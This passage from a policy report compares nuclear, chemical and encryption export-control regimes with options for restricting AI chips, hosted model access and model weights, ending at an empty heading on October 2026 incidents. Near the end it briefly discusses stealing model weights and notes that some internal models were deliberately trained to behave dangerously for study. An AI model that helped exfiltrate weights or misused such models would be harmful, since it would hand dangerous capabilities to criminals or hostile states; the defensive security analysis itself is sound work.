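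CoCom, a committee of the United States and its allies, restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Any member could block a sale. For four decades the bloc had no legal access to the best Western computers and machine tools, though it is uncertain how much this slowed Soviet weapons programmes. In the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company nonetheless sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the 17 members began designing a successor in November 1993 and kept their restrictions until they had one.

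That successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It admitted Russia and dropped CoCom's veto over individual sales. Its members still agree on routine matters, and its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists new or clarified controls on lasers, cameras and ceramic composites. But SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter in the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook, reports that a Russian veto blocked several other additions, and that a growing number of states adopted those controls anyway. WorldECR (2024), a journal on export controls, notes that Russia could also veto its own expulsion. Wassenaar has the wrong membership for AI because Russia has a veto and China, a producer state, is not a member.

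The Missile Technology Control Regime helped end Condor II, a joint missile project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq, around 1990. The regime could do little about North Korea, which never joined and sold missiles to several countries. In 2002, an attempt to stop North Korean Scud missiles from reaching Yemen failed. The Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative* cites that failure as one reason the United States and ten other countries set up the initiative in 2003.

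Members of the Proliferation Security Initiative promise to use their existing powers to search ships and aircraft for weapons materials. The initiative has no secretariat, and the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* notes that it creates no new legal framework. An American official spoke in 2008 of "dozens of successful interdictions", but participants seldom give details. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes one known case from June 2011, when the US Navy intercepted a ship carrying North Korean missile technology. But North Korea was able to help Syria build a nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. The initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) includes neither China nor Russia.

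The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) obliges every state, whether or not it has signed a treaty, to make it illegal for non-state actors to make, buy or move nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for and secure related materials, guard their borders and control exports. By March 2026, 185 states had filed a first report on their measures, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). That is a wide reach for a security rule, but eight states had still not filed a report that was due in October 2004. Filing a report also does not show that a state enforces its laws.

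The committee that oversees the resolution has few means of finding out. In March, only six of its nine expert posts were filled. The United States wants the experts to have more freedom, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly, and one member's opposition has kept them from attending regional meetings. The committee must review the resolution's implementation by December 2027. It has published its first voluntary guide to national export controls, according to *1540er* (2026), the newsletter of the UN disarmament office (UNODA). Many states may need more than a guide, and a United Nations meeting record mentions 33 requests for assistance from 24 countries.

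Resolution 1540 has two limits that matter for AI. It does not cover hacking, and it treats technology as "related materials" only if a treaty, a supplier regime or a national control list already includes it. A model that helps design pathogens would therefore count only after one of these was extended to include it.

### Cooperation between Washington and Moscow

The nuclear arrangements depended on cooperation between two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. Their diplomats wrote much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s, and both countries were founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellite images confirmed it, and South Africa called off the test under Western pressure.

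After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid to secure and dismantle many Soviet weapons. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent their warheads to Russia, and between 1993 and 2013 Russia sold American power companies fuel made from 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium. Most joint work between the United States and Russia on nuclear security ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, has expired.

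Washington and Moscow could cooperate because both already had the bomb and neither wanted others to get it. That shared interest has lasted, though much of the goodwill has gone. Flatoff and Kimball report that at the 2026 conference the five recognised nuclear powers, including China, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United States and China have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. But Washington and Moscow gave up little business by refusing to sell bombs, whereas American and Chinese companies compete to sell AI models around the world.

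### The Khan network

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. The same centrifuges can also enrich uranium for bombs. Breivik and Toft describe how Khan repeatedly entered the enrichment plant without the right clearance and spent 16 days unsupervised with secret designs he had to translate. Dutch intelligence was already watching him, but American officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could keep monitoring him. At the end of 1975 Khan left for Pakistan, probably with centrifuge designs and a list of about a hundred suppliers.

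Pakistan then bought from those suppliers. The Dutch government asked two companies not to deliver 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes, but they did so anyway because no law specifically forbade the sale. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but he won an appeal two years later because nobody had properly served him a summons. Prosecutors did not try again because they could neither serve him in Pakistan nor obtain the documents he had taken, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005).

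From the late 1980s Khan used the same contacts to sell. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), trace his sales to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iraq was also offered help but suspected a trap. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, each with about 100 different parts, for a total of roughly a million components. A Malaysian factory made some of the components, though its owners seemed unaware of what they were for. Turkish workshops assembled motors and power supplies and sent them to Dubai with false end-user certificates (documents naming the final customer), and the network repackaged them there for Libya. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that investigators in South Africa found 200 tons of equipment, worth about $33 million, packed into shipping containers.

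The network operated in 13 countries, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's summary of an IAEA report. Eight of them belong to Wassenaar today and 11 have endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative, but Pakistan has joined neither. Better laws in the European countries would have helped, but the network could move work to places like Malaysia, where export controls were weak.

Intelligence work eventually exposed the network, which American agencies had penetrated by 2000. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that American and Italian officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts from the ship BBC China in an Italian port on 4 October 2003. The seizure depended on years of spying. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts it as a success for the Proliferation Security Initiative, but the initiative had published its principles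 only a month earlier. Libya gave up its weapons programmes that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, received a pardon and was placed under house arrest. Two months later the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540.

Few of the others involved went to prison for long. By 2007 Breivik and Toft counted about 15 people charged in eight countries, with sentences of up to seven years. Three Swiss engineers from the Tinner family pleaded guilty in 2012 and went free because of time already spent in detention. Albright and Rietz note in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the family had helped the CIA break up the network.

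RUSI reports that Khan supplied second-hand centrifuges, some so poor that he had to replace them, and that Libya barely unpacked its equipment because it lacked the capacity to use it. Information was easier to pass on. The Independent quotes the IAEA's finding that much of the network's sensitive material, including weapon designs, existed in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination". An AI model exists entirely in electronic form, and it can also supply some of the expertise that Libya lacked.

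### The weakest-link arithmetic

A simple calculation shows why one weak country can undo the work of many careful ones. Suppose that each of n suppliers stops an illegal purchase with probability 0.95, and that the buyer tries them all. The buyer fails only if every supplier stops the attempt, so the chance of success is

P = 1 − 0.95^n

With five suppliers the buyer succeeds 23 per cent of the time, and with ten, 40 per cent. To keep the buyer's success rate to 5 per cent with ten suppliers, each supplier would have to stop 99.5 per cent of attempts.

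In practice, some suppliers stop more attempts than others. If nine suppliers each stop 99 per cent of attempts and a tenth stops only half, a buyer who tries all ten succeeds 54 per cent of the time. Making the nine careful suppliers perfect would lower that only to 50 per cent, but raising the weak one to 95 per cent would lower it to 13 per cent. Paying for export officers in the weakest country therefore does far more good than tightening controls further in the strongest.

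The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent. But a supplier that refuses a sale can warn the others, and members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group notify one another of refusals for this reason. A failed attempt can also lead to an arrest. Errors can be shared as well, as when every licensing office accepts the same false certificate. The calculation also leaves out price, quality and know-how, all of which caused problems for Khan's customers.

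The biggest omission is the number of things the buyer needs. A centrifuge plant requires many different parts, and a buyer who needs just three, each available from a separate group of five suppliers, gets all three only about 1 per cent of the time. A model's weights are one file, so the buyer has to succeed only once. If that buyer publishes the file, everyone else can get it without going through a supplier.

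### Encryption software in the 1990s

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them, as a munition. Companies could generally export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher with access to a roomful of computers found one such key in eight days.

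By then anyone who wanted stronger encryption could get it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program with much longer keys, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether this was illegal arms export, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Supporters also got around the law by printing the source code as a book, which they could export freely, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. Another programmer, Daniel Bernstein, sued for the right to publish encryption code, and a federal court ruled in 1996 that source code counted as speech under the American constitution.

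In 1993 the government also proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would provide strong encryption while officials held copies of the keys. Few people wanted to buy it, and in 1994 a researcher found a way to bypass the officials' access. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors who didn't face the same export limits. In January 2000 the government gave in and allowed exports of consumer encryption of any strength to most countries. It also let people post encryption source code online as long as they notified the authorities.

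The controls probably made eavesdropping easier for several years, because most people use whatever security comes with their software and the export versions were weak. But they did little against a careful criminal or a foreign government, who could download a better program. They also harmed security long afterwards. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many modern browsers and websites into using the weak keys of the 1990s. Some of the rules have lasted even longer. The University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) records the repeal, from March 2026, of an Israeli encryption order dating from 1974.

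Open-weight models closely resemble encryption software once the weights are public, because the file is just as easy to copy and a court could protect its publication as speech. The comparison is much weaker before publication, because one programmer could write a good encryption program at home, while training a frontier model takes billions of dollars and a large supply of chips. Governments therefore know which companies to talk to before a dangerous model comes out.

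### How far AI resembles earlier weapons

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Large plants and traceable material | Inspectors can visit declared plants | Weapons work can look like medical research | Large training sites partly visible; private use of a model hidden |
| Cost of entry | Very high | Moderate | Moderate | Very high to train, low to run a copy |
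| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine | A large industry | Medicine and farming | Useful in nearly every industry |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs more uranium or plutonium | Every batch needs more ingredients | Organisms can multiply, but handling them takes skill | Perfect copies at almost no cost |
| Private ownership | Weapons belong to states | Companies own most plants | Companies and universities own most laboratories | Companies own nearly all the models |

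In *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2026), Dasdan compares AI with these weapons on eight dimensions and judges it harder to control on most of them. Some of the reasons are not in the table. For instance, leading in AI brings a state prestige, while using chemical weapons brings disgrace. There is also less time to agree on controls for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first nuclear attack, and the Chemical Weapons Convention came 78 years after the first large-scale use of gas in 1915.

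These ratings are one author's judgement, and they concern a race to build superhuman AI. Keeping existing models from terrorists is in some ways easier. The high cost of training drives the race between large companies, but it also keeps the number of suppliers small. There are only two producer states, compared with ten nuclear exporters, so the weakest-link problem is much less severe, at least as long as nobody publishes the models' weights.

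Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, are more pessimistic about borrowing from nuclear controls. They point out that nobody can monitor a model that runs on the user's own hardware, that diplomats lack technical expertise and that the IAEA has no mandate to watch AI models. Their argument is convincing for models people can download. They also argued, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, that training frontier models no longer required a billion-dollar company, but Anthropic's spending on compute suggests otherwise.

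Biology is the nearest parallel to AI, because its materials can multiply and most of the expertise is in civilian hands. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, however, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing it. An AI agreement without any checks could restrain governments that already wanted to comply, but it would give their rivals little reason to trust them.

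### Which form suits which route

A supplier regime suits chips best because only a few countries control the essential steps in making them. Those countries would do better to form their own small group than to work through Wassenaar, where Russia can block additions to the control list. The EU has partly moved in this direction. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the EU's September list of controlled goods included chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits. Interdiction can help catch smuggled chips if they pass through the ports of cooperating states.

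For hosted access, the suppliers are the companies that run the models. Kyle Chan's proposal for common rules and shared warnings about dangerous users would amount to a supplier regime between the United States and China, similar to the one in which nuclear exporters report refusals to one another. The regime could also set minimum identity checks. The shared warnings could expose distillation, but stopping it would require a promise between the two governments, since each controls only its own companies.

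To prevent theft, states need a binding duty to secure model weights, modelled on the requirement in Resolution 1540 to account for and protect dangerous materials. At first, this duty would only need to bind the countries where companies store frontier weights. A duty on every state to outlaw AI-assisted attacks and help investigate them would be useful later, since attackers can work from anywhere. Interdiction would do little against theft, because a thief can send the file over the internet.

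Producer states need to agree to limit the publication of model weights before the weights are released, because the encryption controls showed that a government can do little afterwards. Other countries would lose free models under such an agreement, so they would have reason to oppose it unless they got something in return. The obvious precedent is the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with affordable hosted access to models in place of civilian nuclear technology. To act fast enough, the producers would have to start with a short written understanding and leave any treaty for later.

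None of the four forms of cooperation is well suited to controlling research know-how. Khan learned centrifuge design in an ordinary job, and an export law could not stop people from publishing encryption code in a book. Governments can vet staff and protect secrets at home, but they should plan for the ideas to spread.

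## Agreeing with allies on chip exports

Advanced chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to control because they are physical and expensive, and their supply chain depends on a few firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Each of these countries can hold up production to some extent, but none can run a complete control system alone.

Chip controls need cooperation from two groups of countries. A government that wants to make its own chips needs machines from several countries, so those countries have to agree on what equipment to withhold. Keeping finished chips from a forbidden buyer also takes help from countries that don't make them, because dealers there can import chips legally and resell them to that buyer. For both equipment and chips, governments define the controlled items, align their national lists, license buyers, check how buyers use the items,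 track resale and punish diversion.

### Defining the chip and aligning the lists

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, defines AI chips largely by performance. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists the classifications that need a licence, which cover both chips and the computers that contain them.

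A customer can also misdescribe a chip when ordering it from a factory. American rules therefore require factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless good evidence shows otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule gives some foreign designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Factories outside the United States must do much of the checking.

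The United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan followed with their own in 2023. In November 2023, to stop companies from avoiding the rules by ordering through foreign subsidiaries, BIS began requiring a licence for chips going to any company with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. That group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied, because later changes had left companies unsure.

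The American rules are hard for allies to copy because they keep changing. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, then suspended the change within weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. An ally that had promptly adopted the same rule would now be enforcing it against its own exporters while American exporters didn't have to follow it.

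### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt at a worldwide system was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into tiers. Favoured destinations, including Taiwan, Britain, Spain and Sweden, could receive chips under an exemption. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, the recipient sometimes had to certify that it would not pass on or rent out the chips outside the favoured group. If the chips' combined TPP exceeded 253 million, or about 16,000 of the chips in the example above, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment.

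The rule limited how much computing power countries in the middle tier could install. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* mentions Malaysia, Brazil and India as places where the limits would affect companies' existing data-centre projects. Those companies lobbied against the rule.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). A developer would have needed a licence to send these weights to many foreign data centres, including its own. Published weights were exempt, so the rule restricted deliberate transfers but not open release.

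In principle this was a bargain in which countries got access to chips and models in return for better security. But BIS drew up the tiers itself, and *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) records considerable opposition from American allies as well as from the AI industry. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The control on model weights remained in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally removed it in November 2026 along with most of the rest of the rule. That left the United States without a dedicated export control on model weights.

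### Licensing sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump signalled that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now review licence applications for such sales case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse them.

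Under the Federal Register text, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, so China could receive at most a third of the two countries' combined total. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and that exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users from countries such as Iran, North Korea and Russia.

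These conditions would let American officials learn something about who uses the chips inside China, which a ban cannot do. But they take effect only if someone buys the chips. According to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, no H200 had reportedly reached China by late May 2026. The Commerce Department had reportedly issued licences to some Chinese firms, but Beijing was restricting purchases.

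### Checking end use and tracking resale

A buyer may still divert chips after the seller has obtained a licence or concluded that it does not need one. BIS guidance from May 2025 lists warning signs, such as an unknown delivery address, a parent company that nobody can locate, or a data centre that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure to run the chips. Sellers should check when the customer was founded and who owns it, and ask for an end-user certificate. The Khan network used false end-user certificates to get centrifuge parts to Dubai, so a signed form is weak evidence unless someone visits the site.

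The largest public case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, though only some of the chips may have gone to China.

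ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore's police inspected Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. At least four months passed before the Commerce Department requested the records, which is about as long as the whole lead time on some estimates.

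Singapore has confirmed its own investigation into possible false declarations about servers shipped through its port to Malaysia. The United States needed Singapore's help because American agents have no authority to search buildings there. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a rupture with China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the matter.

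Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives a high risk of diversion as the reason. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The exemption spares BIS a lot of paperwork, but it gives an American cloud company in Malaysia an advantage over a Malaysian one. That makes it harder to win over the Malaysian government, whose customs officers have to catch smugglers.

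BIS also warns that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American control system. Such threats can persuade a government that knowingly tolerates evasion, but one that lacks trained inspectors needs money and training instead. Because the weakest enforcement limits how well the controls work overall, improving it would probably do more than tightening enforcement where it is already strong.

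A cheaper way to track resale would be to have each chip report its location. Under a Senate proposal, the Commerce Department would track AI chips to detect diversion to unauthorised places. The method that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is accurate only to tens or hundreds of kilometres, so it might not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian cities just across the strait, but it could easily distinguish either from Shanghai. BIS would still have to decide what to do about a chip that stops reporting, since it may be broken, switched off or smuggled. Location checks also cannot detect misuse by a customer who never moves the chip.

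### Rented computing power

In January 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and confirmed that view in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a data centre in a third country could therefore legally rent a Chinese company the same chips that the company needed a licence to import. The House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but the administration acted by regulation before the bill became law.

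The November rule leaves the old opinion largely in place and controls the chips instead of the rental service. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. In the earlier example, that is 750 chips. If a data centre crosses the threshold after receiving its chips, the operator needs a licence to continue. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS decides each application on its merits.

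The threshold applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres whose networks let them work as one. A Chinese developer could still try to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. Training one model across scattered sites is difficult, though researchers are getting better at it. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show users. Since the same chips can train other kinds of model, the exemption works only if the operator knows what its customer is running.

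The rule applies to American-controlled chips anywhere, even inside foreign equipment. A data centre in France or Japan may therefore need American permission to serve a Chinese client. Washington could impose the rule without an agreement because it controls the supply of chips. Enforcing it is harder without one because a foreign operator's records are abroad, and the host government may see no reason to demand them.

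### What allies say about cost and coercion

The main dispute with allies is over chipmaking equipment. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would require them to adopt American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers within 150 days. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reports that the bill targets immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, which print circuits with short-wavelength light, and support for machines already in China.

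The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk. The German company Zeiss, which supplies ASML, warned that European firms would bear a disproportionate share of the burden. The Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes called the bill disastrous for ASML and therefore for the Dutch economy.

The other objection is that allies should make their own export decisions. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from Chinese state media, quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling the bill "extremely unwise". The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, insisted during a visit to Beijing that the Netherlands must decide on its own exports. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), relaying a Politico story,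 reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. At the meeting, the EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He also offered closer coordination with the United States, provided the two sides met as equals.

Allies' objections about cost and about coercion need different remedies. Washington could reduce the cost with compensation, a slower timetable or exemptions. The South Korean newspaper 부산일보, in *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), reports that the latest text of Congress's defense bill exempts the existing Chinese factories of foreign companies such as Samsung and SK from the new equipment controls. That makes the bill easier for Seoul to accept, though it leaves some advanced equipment legally in China. Exemptions would not resolve the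 Dutch complaint about sovereignty, because the allies would still need a say in the rules, like CoCom's members, any of whom could block a sale.

There is a reasonable case for pressuring allies to join. Equipment controls work only if every major supplier takes part, because a supplier that stays out can take the business the others give up. Voluntary talks may also produce only the controls that the most reluctant government will accept. But ASML's cooperation has to last for years, and a government that joined under threat has little reason to investigate its own exporters vigorously.

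In July, US lawmakers added the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). They also added the Chip Security Act, on tracking, and the AI Overwatch Act, on sales to China. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). On 8 December, a senior House Republican published the full defence bill with three chip measures in it, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, expected a House vote as early as that week.

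| Measure | Purpose | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American controls of October 2022 | License AI chips and chipmaking equipment | In force and much expanded |
| Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 | Control exports under national law | Congress wants them to match American restrictions |
| Headquarters rule, November 2023 | Cover foreign subsidiaries of companies from embargoed countries | In force |
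| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | License chips worldwide and control closed weights | Never enforced; formally withdrawn in November 2026 |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Cover affiliates of blacklisted companies | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| H200 policy, January 2026 | Allow conditional sales to China | Case-by-case licensing continues; no reported deliveries as of May |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Limit rented computing power and diversion | In force; public comments open until 19 January 2027 |
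| MATCH, Chip Security and AI Overwatch Acts | Align allies, track chips and ban newer chips for China | In the defence bill, but not yet law |

### Two aims in the same rules

American officials seldom separate their two reasons for chip controls, which are to slow China's development of AI and to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, criminals and hostile governments. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the Diffusion Rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from "malicious actors", but much of the rule dealt with large clusters for training new models. The remote-access rule puts China in the same country group as Iran and North Korea, and BIS justifies it by citing weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

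Slowing China requires different controls from keeping chips away from rogue states and terrorists. Slowing a country of China's size means limiting hundreds of thousands of chips and the machines that make them, year after year, at great cost to companies such as ASML. Denying chips to North Korea means catching much smaller purchases. Chinese help would make this easier, because smugglers can also buy from Chinese dealers. The MATCH Act does almost nothing to keep chips from rogue states or terrorists, since terrorist groups are not going to build chip factories.

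The aims conflict most directly over China's own chip industry. CSIS reports the argument, made by Nvidia's Jensen Huang among others, that export bans speed up China's efforts to supply itself. If so, restrictions on China could eventually give Iran and Russia a supplier of advanced chips whose sales Washington cannot license. BIS has anticipated part of this problem by warning that anyone, anywhere, who uses advanced Chinese chips risks violating American law, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes. The warning may deter a London bank but is unlikely to deter the Iranian government. Huang's argument also has a limit, because Beijing wants self-sufficiency anyway and reportedly kept its companies from buying the H200 when export rules allowed it.

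Concern for relations with China can also weaken enforcement. If Trump was right about why the Commerce Department moved slowly against Megaspeed, officials tolerated a suspected smuggling route to protect those relations. An investigator concerned only with keeping chips from pariah states would have had less reason to wait.

None of the European objections to the MATCH Act is a defence of selling chips to Iran or North Korea, so allies would probably accept a separate agreement on those countries, weapons programmes and criminal buyers much sooner than one on China. The agreement could build on a May 2025 policy, described in Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, that warns cloud companies about customers who train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That policy singles out customers from China and other embargoed countries. A version based only on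 what customers do could apply to everyone, and China could sign it.

Separating the aims would require companies to follow two sets of rules, and chips that reach China under the looser set could be diverted from there to Iran. American negotiators would also find it harder to present the China controls to allies as a matter of common safety. But while the aims are combined, a dispute over ASML's revenue can delay cooperation on which the allies already largely agree.

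### Groups that only need to run a model

Chip controls are a minor obstacle for a small group that wants to run an existing model, because it needs few chips. Eight data-centre chips, for example, are about 1 per cent of the amount that brings a foreign data centre under the remote-access rule. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, and a criminal gang can register a company in a country that is not on the list.

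Even better enforcement of export controls could not keep every chip from small groups. At an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, Megaspeed's reported $12 billion would have bought 300,000 chips. A tracking system that accounted for 99.99 per cent of them would still lose 30, enough for several small groups. Losing 30 chips makes no difference to China's ability to train a frontier model, so the same system could work very well against China and still fail to stop small groups.

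A group that wanted to run thousands of AI agents at once would need more chips and be easier to notice. It could still spread its rentals among several providers or use someone else's account, as the attackers with stolen keys did. Cloud companies can make this harder by checking customers' identities and watching for misuse, even on rentals far below 750 chips. Those checks would have to cover customers from every country, including the allies' own citizens.

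Chip controls may help indirectly by slowing the developers who publish weights. The leading open-weight models come from China, and a developer with fewer chips may take longer to catch up with the frontier, although distillation can make up for some of the missing chips. The evidence is weak so far. UK AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability shrank by two or three months between 2025 and 2026, while most of the controls were in force, though it might have shrunk more without them. Even one extra month of lag would give defenders more time against everyone who downloads those models, including groups that export licensing would miss.

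## Protecting model weights, research secrets and model outputs across borders

Chip controls are little help once a model has leaked. A developer can lose its lead when a thief copies the weights, an employee passes on the methods used to produce them, or a competitor trains on the model's outputs. The people responsible are often in another country, so the developer's government can seldom deal with them alone.

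### Five levels of protection for weights

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published the most widely used scale for the security of model weights. The scale ranks protection by the attackers it should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scale and extends it to research secrets.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation |
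|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
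| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders have less money and skill than a crime syndicate, but they already have access. A company at SL3 should be able to keep out criminals and terrorists, but probably not a determined government that might pass the weights on. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. There are so few frontier developers that each should expect to be a target.

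In June 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures in place, such as Anthropic's rule that only approved programs may run on certain systems. Anthropic describes its security more cautiously in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but says it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

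Developers can help protect model weights by limiting how fast data can leave their network. At 100 megabytes per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in under three hours. At one megabyte per second, it would take more than 11 days, giving the security team more time to notice. The limit would not stop someone from carrying the model out on a storage drive.

Isolating the most sensitive systems from the internet would give stronger protection. In May Anthropic doubted that this was feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation reduces productivity, though without matching physical security, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It aims to complete a wider set of security improvements by July 2027. Going by current estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones, anyone may be able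 to download a model as good at hacking as today's best by then, so the improvements will mainly protect later models.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends first protecting models that companies use only internally. Some of these have no safeguards, and researchers have deliberately trained others to behave dangerously in order to study them. A thief could misuse either kind without having to remove safeguards.

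### What the October 2026 incidents exposed

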